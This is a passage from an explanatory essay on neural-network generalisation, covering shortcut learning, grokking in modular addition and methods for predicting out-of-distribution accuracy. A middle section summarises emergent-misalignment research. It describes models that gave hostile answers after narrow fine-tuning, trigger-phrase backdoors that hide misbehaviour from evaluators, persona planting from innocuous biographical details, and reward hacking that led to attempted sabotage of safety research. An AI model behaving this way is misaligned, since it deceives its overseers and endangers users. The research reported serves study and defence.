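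D'Amour and colleagues found the same kind of ambiguity in neural networks, which have far more weights than this model has rates. They trained 50 copies of an image network on ImageNet, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy on pixelated photographs varied more than ten times as much from copy to copy.

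The effect can be much larger in language. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On new sentences similar to the training data, the copies' accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. The researchers also tested them on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. All the copies started from the same pretrained model and used the same training samples, so the differences came from the random starting weights of the final layer and the order of the samples.

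Chance can also affect which goal a network learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it usually went to the gem. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version of the task. They traced the preference to the colour channel an agent had learned to detect its target with. The preference could change when they repeated the training with different random numbers, so the original result may not reflect a general preference for colour over shape.

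### From insecure code to hostile answers

The shortcuts described so far led to wrong answers or actions within the task the network was trained for. A language model can also apply what it learned from a narrow set of samples to completely different subjects.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of new samples. In each of the 6,000 samples, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers praised violence, gave dangerous advice or recommended that AI enslave humanity.

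On eight questions the researchers selected, about 20% of the answers were misaligned in this sense, compared with none from the original model. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. Another language model scored the answers. The rate depended heavily on the question and on the answer format the researchers requested. The journal version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), reports rates as high as 50% in some models.

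Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, so fine-tuning on code in general was not responsible. In another training set, the assistant gave the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a class on computer security. The model trained on that set gave almost no misaligned answers, so the flaws in the code can't explain the result by themselves. The assistant secretly acted against the user's interests only in the original set, and the model trained on that set apparently extended this property to other subjects.

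The fine-tuning doesn't seem to have simply worn away the model's earlier safety training. Betley and colleagues compared the insecure-code model with one fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model usually still refused such requests, while the other complied far more often, yet the insecure-code model gave more misaligned answers to ordinary questions. In a further experiment, the training code was insecure only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and almost never without it, so an evaluator who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

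The effect does not depend on code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Up to 40% of the resulting answers were misaligned. Nearly all the answers were coherent, whereas smaller models trained on insecure code often gave muddled ones. This coherence counters the objection that the original effect might only reflect damage to the model's general abilities.

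### The internal feature behind the change

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model by using a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning. Several features had become more active in the misaligned models. The one with the strongest effect, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, responded in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activations made such answers less common.

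This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the feature and observed the effect. It also suggests why such a small training set could have broad effects. The original model had already learned to write like many kinds of people, and fine-tuning only had to make it more likely to write like one of them. However, the name "toxic persona" is the researchers' interpretation.

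A model trained on bad medical advice could in principle learn to give bad advice only about medicine. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) examines why models usually learn a general solution instead, which is to give harmful advice whatever the subject. The researchers produced a narrowly misaligned model by adding a penalty for changing its answers outside medicine. The general solution fitted the bad medical advice better than the narrow one for a given size of weight change, and random changes to the weights degraded it less. For this model, the general solution therefore seems to be easier to learn, and training without the penalty tends to find it first.

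### Old bird names and the nineteenth century

The broad property need not be harmful. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. Afterwards it often answered unrelated questions as if the current century were the nineteenth, for example by naming the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. The training examples fitted both "use old names for birds" and "answer as someone in that period would", and the model had partly learned the second.

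In another experiment, researchers trained a model on 90 personal details that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner's music. No detail was harmful or unique to him, so someone checking them one by one would have had no reason to remove any. But after training on all of them, the model took on his identity and gave misaligned answers on other subjects.

A third model learned the benevolent aims of the robot in the film *Terminator 2*. When the researchers told it that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the murderous aims of the robot in that film. No fine-tuning sample had shown this behaviour. The model must have drawn on what it had learned about the films from its original training text, so nobody could have predicted the result from the fine-tuning samples alone.

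### Changing what the network learns

The most direct remedy is to add training samples that have one of the competing properties but not the other. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in about 2% of the training levels was enough to make the agent go for it much more often. A few such levels can have a large effect because they are the only ones in which running to the end earns less reward than finding the coin.

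Changing the description of the samples can also work, as the security class showed. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a general method. During fine-tuning, the researchers added an instruction that asked for the unwanted behaviour, such as one telling the model to be malicious. When they tested the model without the instruction, it gave far fewer misaligned answers. This is probably because the instruction already accounts for the bad behaviour in the samples, so training does less to change how the model behaves without it.

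MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. An Anthropic model learned to cheat on programming tasks by making tests pass without solving the problem. It then behaved badly in other situations too, and sometimes tried to sabotage safety research. When the training instructions presented this kind of cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

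Further training can also reverse the change. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless samples restored normal answers. But someone has to notice the problem first, and a model that misbehaves only in response to a trigger could pass the usual tests.

Most of these methods require the researchers to know which property to separate from the intended one. Zech and colleagues could balance pneumonia rates between hospitals because they knew where each image came from. Within Mount Sinai, another network could distinguish X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The researchers discovered only when they looked through the images by hand that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored the emergency department's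 images with black and white reversed.

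## A network whose function is known in full: addition modulo a prime

Researchers who look through images by hand, as Zech and colleagues did, can miss shortcuts. Reading a network's function from its weights would be more reliable. Researchers have come closest to doing so with small networks that add numbers modulo a prime. Adding modulo 113 means adding as usual and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

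### Late success on unseen pairs

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a single-layer transformer on this task. Each number from 0 to 112 had its own input unit. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. They also used weight decay, the penalty on large weights.

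The network had memorised its training pairs after about 1,400 passes through them, but still did badly on pairs it had not seen. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose steeply only after around 10,000 passes, reaching nearly 100%. This delayed success is called grokking, after *Grokking* (2022), in which Power, Burda and colleagues first reported it.

### Adding by rotation

The network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is the frequency. The first weights turn a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and do the same for b. The attention layer and the hidden units then combine these values according to two identities from school trigonometry:

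cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The results give the position of a + b on the circle. A full turn leads back to the same point, so the network needs no separate step to find the remainder. The score for each possible answer c is

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

added up over several frequencies. The factors cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the output weights can supply. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

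Take 3 + 5 modulo 7, which is 1. At frequency 1, w is 2π/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The cosine and sine are −0.901 and 0.434 for the number 3, and −0.223 and −0.975 for the number 5. The identities give

cos(w(3 + 5)) = (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) ≈ 0.62

sin(w(3 + 5)) = (0.434)(−0.223) + (−0.901)(−0.975) ≈ 0.78

This is the point at 51.4 degrees, which represents the number 1. The table shows the scores for all seven answers, with a second frequency added.

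| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

One frequency is enough to give the correct answer the highest score, but adding the second increases its lead from 0.38 to 1.60. With 113 numbers, the extra frequencies matter more. At frequency 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct one, but at frequency 35 the same answer scores −0.990. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

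### Removing and keeping frequencies

A formula can match a network's outputs without describing how the network produces them. Nanda and colleagues therefore changed the network's internal values and measured the effect on the loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gives the correct answer. Giving all 113 answers equal probability results in a loss of 4.73. The hidden units affect the scores almost entirely through ten directions in their state space, one for the cosine and one for the sine of each frequency.

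| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| none | 0.00000024 |
| keep only the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| remove the ten directions | 5.27 |
| keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |

Removing the ten directions makes the network do worse than guessing, but keeping only those directions makes it do slightly better than before, so the rest was mostly noise. Four networks with other random starting weights used the same algorithm with different frequencies. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports a similar test on models trained to do modular arithmetic in several artificial languages, where five frequencies were again both sufficient and necessary.

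The description still had a gap. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues showed which products come out of the hidden layer, but not how its ReLU units compute them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a fuller account for a simpler network without attention in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. Each of its hidden units works at one frequency and produces the correct signal mixed with errors. The errors differ from unit to unit and largely cancel when the output layer adds them up. If every frequency has equally many units and their errors balance, the score for answer c is proportional to

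−1 + (p/2)·[c = a + b] + (p/4)·[c = 2a] + (p/4)·[c = 2b]

where p is the modulus, each bracket is 1 if the equation holds modulo p and 0 otherwise, and a and b differ. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the correct answer 1 gets 2.5, the answers 6 and 3 get 0.75 because they are twice 3 and twice 5, and the others get −1. The network thus has a systematic tendency towards two particular wrong answers, although it never gives them once its weights are large enough.

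### What changes before the accuracy does

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They computed a restricted loss, using only the five final frequencies, and an excluded loss on the training pairs, using everything except those frequencies. Until about pass 1,400, the excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, so the network was getting its answers without the algorithm. From then until about pass 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, so the algorithm was forming, although accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. That accuracy jumped in the next few thousand passes, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorised answers.

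Wurgaft and colleagues observed the reverse order, with networks generalising first and memorising later. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes grokking as a competition between two solutions that differ in efficiency under weight decay. The network learns to memorise quickly, but memorising becomes less efficient as the number of training pairs grows, as in Wurgaft and colleagues' trade-off. The experiments fit this account. With 60% or more of the pairs, the network generalised at once, and with 20% or less it had not generalised after 40,000 passes. It never generalised without weight decay or a similar restraint.

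*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) suggests that the algorithm may be present even earlier. Its networks trained on data with so many wrong labels that their accuracy was only 0.40%. The researchers read the positions of the waves from the weights and used them to build idealised networks, which reached 95.8%. But some of that accuracy comes from the researchers' knowledge of what shape the finished waves should have.

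None of this explains why training finds waves, as *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) observes. A study by He and colleagues answers part of the question. When the starting weights are small, every hidden unit begins with a mixture of all frequencies, and the frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned between the input and output weights grows fastest and takes over the unit. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when a network would grok, and their measures require knowing the final algorithm.

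Grokking also occurs without this algorithm. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it even in linear regression.

### Why the algorithm covers unseen pairs

With 30% of the pairs in the training set, each number appears about 34 times in first place and 34 times in second place, which is enough for training to put it in the right position on each circle. The identities then hold for any two numbers, whether or not they appeared together, so the network processes an unseen pair exactly as it processes the training pairs.

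All pairs with the same sum give the same values of cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). This fits Shea's account, with the sum as the shared property. The explanation is more complete than the one for photographs of dogs, because one can prove that the operations give the right sum.

A network can answer some test pairs correctly without having learned the algorithm. He et al. trained a network on 75% of the pairs modulo 23. While it was still memorising, it got a test pair right if it had trained on the same two numbers in the opposite order, but it failed on all the others. The network first adds the codes of the two numbers, so 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 are the same input to it.

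The algorithm also works only for numbers whose cosine and sine values the network has learned. Nanda and colleagues' network has no input unit for 113 or −4. If 57 had an input unit but never appeared in training, the weights from that unit would stay untrained, as in Marcus's copying task. The formula would still hold for 57, but the network would lack the cosine and sine values needed to apply it.

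### A second algorithm with the same answers

A perfect score does not show that a network uses the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained transformers on addition modulo 59. Some used the algorithm described above, which they call the Clock. Others used one they call the Pizza, which takes the point halfway between the positions of a and b:

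½(cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

This point lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre at half the angle of a + b. The network still has to double that angle. It can do so without multiplying, because |cos(t)| − |sin(t)| is roughly cos(2t), and ReLU units can easily produce absolute values. The resulting score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

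The second factor is the Clock's score, and the first shrinks all scores when a and b lie far apart on the circle. Modulo 7, the sums 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all equal 1. At frequency 1, the Clock gives the correct answer a score of 1.00 in each case, while the Pizza gives it 1.00, 0.62 and 0.22. If two numbers are opposite each other, like 1 and 7 on an ordinary clock, the point halfway between them is the centre, whatever their sum. Networks get around this by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one can be close together on another.

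Zhong and colleagues tested the two formulas on a network whose attention layer always treated both numbers equally. When they kept only one of its circles, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula for 75%. The network got 33% of all pairs right with that one circle and 91% with three, compared with 100% for a Clock network with three circles. Networks with stronger attention tended to learn the Clock, and those with wider layers tended to learn the Pizza.

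Many networks seemed to use neither. Among one-layer networks with perfect accuracy on the held-out pairs, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles, and among deeper ones only 6% to 12% did. The test for circles was strict, so some of the rest may have used a close variant, but others clearly arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

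Some later work treats the Clock and the Pizza as versions of one algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes that both approximate the same map from two angles to one, with different steps in between. They may well be the same at that level of description. But only the Pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle, so predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires a description detailed enough to distinguish them.

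### From a description to a guarantee

A description of a network's algorithm usually leaves out small effects, which could add up to wrong answers. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) therefore turned such descriptions into proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their networks were transformers with a single attention layer that had to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The attention weight on a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1, and the network then copies the number that gets the most attention.

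Each proof consists of a calculation on the network's weights and an argument that the result cannot exceed the network's true accuracy. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so one way to prove a bound is to try them all. The other proofs are shorter because they use knowledge of how the network works. The table gives averages over 151 networks.

| What the proof checks | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
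|---|---|---|
| every input | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| only inputs with at most three different numbers | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| worst cases for whole groups of inputs | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. It works because a network of this design that answers correctly on certain inputs with fewer different numbers must also answer correctly on the original input. The third proof uses the rest of the description, including the fact that the attention a number gets depends almost entirely on its size. A version that left out which quantities barely vary was about as long but guaranteed only 34.9%. A more accurate description can therefore improve the guarantee without lengthening the proof.

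The guarantee falls because a proof has to cover the worst case for anything the description leaves out. When Gross and colleagues simplified several weight matrices in a row, the error in each was small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, which would be a serious obstacle for networks with many layers.

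According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers have since extended the method to modular addition, and more detailed explanations again gave better guarantees. People still have to write the proofs by hand, which prevents their use on larger models. For addition modulo 113, a computer can check all 12,769 pairs almost instantly, so nobody needs a proof to know the network's accuracy. Shorter proofs would be useful for tasks with too many inputs to check, such as adding ten-digit numbers.

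### Addition in language models

Language models learn to add such numbers from text, and researchers have not found a single algorithm that accounts for their answers. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) concludes that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics", many hidden units that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range. Each unit raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern, and the combined scores can single out one answer. The paper's list of patterns is incomplete, because some units that affected the answers matched none of them.

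*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) found, as *Close enough?* (2026) summarises it, that slow waves in the hidden units give the approximate size of the answer, while fast waves in the attention layers determine remainders, such as whether the answer is odd or even. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found that three language models represent numbers on a helix, which combines positions on circles with a position along a line. In one model, layers 14 to 18 built the helix for a + b from those for a and b, and layers 19 to 27 turned it into an answer. The study identifies this method with the Clock.

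The two accounts overlap, since a unit that responds to every answer ending in 5 follows a simple rule and its activity also repeats with a period of ten. The accounts differ on whether such units are parts of one procedure or a loose collection, and the evidence doesn't yet settle this. The units seem fairly general, since *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found a small core of them active in formulas, program code and word problems.

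How numbers are encoded also affects which method a model learns. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch. When the encoding split long numbers into pieces, the model had to compute each piece of the answer as a sum modulo 1,000, and circles formed. When each number had a single code, several methods worked, and whether circles appeared depended on the procedure that adjusted the weights. Knowing the task is also not enough to infer the method. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama, a language model from Meta, uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts such as hours and months, even though a clock-like algorithm seems well suited to them.

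Even a partial description can explain particular mistakes. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) traces models' errors in long sums to wrong internal carries. It assumes a model usually adds the digits in each column correctly, so a digit that is too high by 1 means the model carried a 1 when it shouldn't have. In 748 + 351 = 1,099, for example, the last two columns add up to 99, which is 1 short of carrying into the hundreds. A small disturbance in the model's internal estimate could push it over that threshold and produce 1,199.

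## Predicting where correct performance will hold

Engineers usually have to decide whether to rely on a network before they have seen most of the inputs it will receive. If Shea is right, they can use their knowledge of its training samples and training task to predict which new inputs it will respond to correctly.

Shea's account of representation suggests that we can predict a network's success only by assuming that its internal states are true, because the account treats their content as the condition under which behaviour succeeds. He thinks this assumption is justified only while the system still responds to the relevant property, in surroundings similar to those in which it developed.

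Knowing the training samples and the task is not enough to predict where a network will perform correctly. McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT shared both, but their performance on reversed sentences varied so widely that no single prediction could have been right for all of them. Shea's claim would be more defensible if it also required knowing which embedded function the particular network has acquired.

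### What a prediction needs

Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels. To predict its accuracy on new photographs, we need to know which property it tracks, how reliably it detects that property in those photographs, and how often the property still goes with the right answer. Let r be the probability that the network detects the property correctly, and g the probability that the property indicates the right animal. If the two kinds of error are independent, then

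accuracy = r·g + (1 − r)(1 − g)

The last term covers cases where two errors cancel out, for example when the network mistakes sand for grass and the animal on the sand happens to be a cow.

The numbers in the table are invented. One network tracks the animal's shape and the other tracks the ground.

| Photographs | Property tracked | r | g | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same source as in training | shape | 0.90 | 1.00 | 90% |
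| same source as in training | ground | 0.98 | 0.93 | 91% |
| a zoo at dusk | shape | 0.80 | 1.00 | 80% |
| a zoo at dusk | ground | 0.95 | 0.50 | 50% |
| farms and deserts from the air | shape | 0.60 | 1.00 | 60% |
| farms and deserts from the air | ground | 0.99 | 0.93 | 92% |

The two networks are almost equally accurate on familiar photographs. On zoo photographs, where both animals stand on both kinds of ground, the network that tracks the ground does no better than guessing. On aerial photographs, where the animals are tiny, it does much better than the other network. A network that relies on a shortcut can therefore be more accurate on some new inputs than one that tracks the intended property.

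Each of these facts needs its own evidence. The training samples show which properties went with the right answer. Usually several did, so finding out which one the network tracks requires experiments on the network. Its reliability on photographs taken at dusk depends on both the network and the photographs. Finding out whether cows at the zoo stand on grass requires information about the zoo, which experiments on the network can't provide.

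### Accuracy on familiar data as a guide

One can also try to predict accuracy without knowing any of this, by looking at how other networks fared. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and tested each one on new samples from its training source and on samples from a different source. They plotted the two accuracies against each other, after stretching both axes with the inverse of Φ, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For many pairs of sources, the points fell close to a straight line:

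Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new source) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar source) + b

For illustration, suppose a is 1 and b is −0.5. A network that gets 80% right on the familiar source should get about 63% right on the new one, a network that gets 90% should get 78%, and one that gets 95% should get 87%.

Some of the fits were very close, with an R² of 0.997 for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR10 and tested on CIFAR-10.2, a later collection built in much the same way. For satellite photographs from later years, Miller and colleagues scored each model on the region of the world where it did worst, and R² was 0.984. Changing a model's size, training time or number of training samples moved it along the same line.

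Older methods such as nearest neighbours and kernel machines fell on the same lines as deep networks. The relation is therefore useful for prediction, because one can apply it without knowing how a model works. For the same reason, we learn little about how a model works from finding that it falls on the line.

The line also predicts only the share of answers that will be correct, not which inputs the network will get right. Measuring a and b requires correct answers for samples from the new source. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to reduce the need for these answers by counting how often pairs of networks give the same answer, whether or not it is right. A weakness of this method is that two networks that use the same shortcut will agree on photographs they both get wrong.

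### Where the line breaks down

In several of Miller and colleagues' own tests, the results did not fall closely along a single line. For photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, R² was 0.88 for networks that had first trained on ImageNet and 0.54 for those that had not, and the two groups followed different lines. CLIP, which trained on different data, also falls far from the usual line for sketches.

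The clearest exception was a set of tissue samples in which the network had to detect tumours. The new samples came from a hospital that was not in the training set and that stained and imaged tissue differently. Models that were 95% accurate on samples from the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, to 95% on samples from the new one. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Training on more heavily altered copies of the images reduced it considerably, but some remained.

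The relation can reverse. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was less than 5. They coloured the digits so that colour partly indicated the answer, and they gave some training samples the wrong label. They trained every network until it fitted all the labels, including the wrong ones. The test digits had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and answer. Networks that did better on the training source also did better on the test digits when few training labels were wrong, but did worse on them when many were.

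The same thing happened with satellite photographs in which the region partly indicated the correct label. Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 networks on these photographs, and in some runs they gave half of the training samples noisy labels. Among networks that fitted all the noisy labels, those with higher accuracy on the familiar source tended to have lower accuracy on the new one. The relation was still positive, but weaker, among networks that stopped training earlier or were otherwise unable to fit all the labels. It was also positive without noisy labels, so the misleading link between region and label alone was not enough to reverse it.

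Their explanation is that to fit a wrongly labelled sample, a network has to use something that distinguishes that sample from similar ones with correct labels, and features irrelevant to the task can serve this purpose. These features do little harm on data from the familiar source, but a shift that changes many of them at once can change the network's answer.

Sanyal and colleagues proved this for a linear classifier, which answers "positive" if a weighted sum of the input's features is above zero. Suppose it gives weight to n irrelevant features, and the shift changes only these. If the shift tends to work against the weights, the probability that it turns a correct positive answer into a wrong one is at least

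1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = n(τγ − C/n)² / (2σ²M²)

Here τ and M are the sizes of the smallest and largest weights on the irrelevant features. γ is the average distance that the shift moves these features against their weights, σ is the spread of the shift, and C is the largest sum that any positive input produces. The result applies when C is at most nτγ. With the invented values τ = M = 0.1, γ = σ = 1 and C = 5, the probability is at least 57% for 60 irrelevant features and more than 99.9% for 100.

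More training data does not necessarily improve accuracy on a new source. In experiments with a linear classifier and a fixed share of wrong labels, larger training sets raised accuracy on the source of the training data but lowered it on the new one. A larger set contains more wrong labels, and the classifier used more irrelevant features to fit them.

Anyone who relies on the line therefore needs to know something about the training data and how closely the network fitted it, which a score on familiar data can't show.

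### Checking whether the usual mechanism is at work

A network's internal activations might show whether it is processing a new input in the way that normally leads to correct answers. Huang, Tao and colleagues tested this idea on the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025).

The researchers used five tasks. In one, the model has to complete a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a drink to" with the right name. In another, it has to say whether a price lies between two bounds. The others were recalling facts, answering multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and following an instruction. For each task, they started from earlier research that had proposed and checked a description of the steps the model takes to reach its answer. In the price task, the model compares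 the price with each bound and answers "yes" if the price lies between them.

Huang and colleagues then located the intermediate results in the model's state space. Their procedure searches for a set of directions, the rows of a matrix Q, that carry one intermediate result. To test a candidate, it takes the activations h₁ and h₂ for two inputs and replaces the part of h₁ that lies along those directions with the corresponding part of h₂:

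h = (I − QᵀQ)h₁ + QᵀQh₂

If Q is right, the model should now answer as the description predicts for an input with this one result swapped.

The first of their two methods for predicting correctness is *counterfactual simulation*, which performs such swaps with a new input. Suppose the new input is a sentence with unfamiliar names, and the model completes it with the name that came first. The method takes the part of the model's activations that should carry "the first name" and inserts it into sentences that the model is known to complete correctly, such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Anna gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Tom". If the inserted part does carry "the first name", the model will answer "Anna" instead. The more often such swaps work, the more likely it is that the model used its normal procedure on the new sentence, and the higher the method scores its answer.

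The other method, *value probing*, takes less compute. It trains a linear classifier on only familiar inputs to distinguish the possible values of the intermediate result, then applies the classifier to the new input. If the new input's point lies between the groups of familiar points or outside them all, the classifier often has low confidence, and the method predicts that the network will answer incorrectly. This is similar to checking whether the input falls in one of Shea's clusters, but only along directions known to affect the answer.

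Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two that don't use the mechanism. One uses the model's confidence, the probability it gives to the words of its answer. The other trains a classifier on the activations at the last word or word piece of the question, using examples of right and wrong answers. They changed the inputs in ways that left the task the same but made the model less accurate. For one such change per task, the table shows each method's AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones. For confidence, it shows the best of four versions.

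| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Classifier on last position | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| prices, different currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| names, different language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| facts, different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| multiple choice, distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
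| instruction, rephrased | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes tested, and its average AUC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. Value probing was only occasionally competitive. Good results on familiar data may not carry over to changed inputs. The classifier on the last position had an AUC of 0.955 on unchanged price questions, higher than that of counterfactual simulation, but its AUC fell to 0.627 when the currency format changed. This classifier had itself learned from samples, and the patterns it had learned to use no longer reliably indicated a correct answer.

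The results also bear on Shea's claim. Changing the currency sign lowered the model's accuracy by five points, and spelling mistakes lowered it by 16. Someone who knew that the model compares a price with two bounds would have expected the currency sign to make no difference. That description of the function was right for most inputs, but it didn't identify the inputs on which the model would fail. Counterfactual simulation often could identify them, because it checks each input separately.

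However, this check works only after the model has processed the new input, so it helps decide whether to trust a particular answer but doesn't mark out the range of correct performance in advance. It also requires researchers to know the relevant mechanism. On unchanged multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence was at least as good a guide, probably because researchers knew only how the model handles the format, not how it works out answers in law or algebra. Huang and colleagues also kept the correct procedure the same throughout. If the tracked property no longer matched the right answer, as happens with the ground in the zoo photographs, the usual mechanism would run normally but produce wrong answers, and the method would still score them highly.

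### Planets without Newton's law

A network's correct outputs don't by themselves show what mechanism produced them, since systems with quite different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, criticise research that uses networks as models of the brain for inferring mechanism from success. Researchers reason that if a network worked as the brain does, its outputs would match measurements of people. When they find a match, they conclude that the network does what people do, which is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Guest and Martin also point out that researchers rarely draw the opposite conclusion from a mismatch. When a network takes a slightly altered photograph of a panda for a gibbon, they tend to propose changes to the network or its training instead of concluding that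 it doesn't work like human vision.

A match can still be evidence for a mechanism if the alternatives are unlikely. With planets, there is a well-known alternative. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses and could predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by a force between the sun and each planet,

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also answers questions about forces, which Kepler's ellipses don't.

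*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law. The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. The network received the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals and had to predict the next ones. On solar systems outside the training set, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

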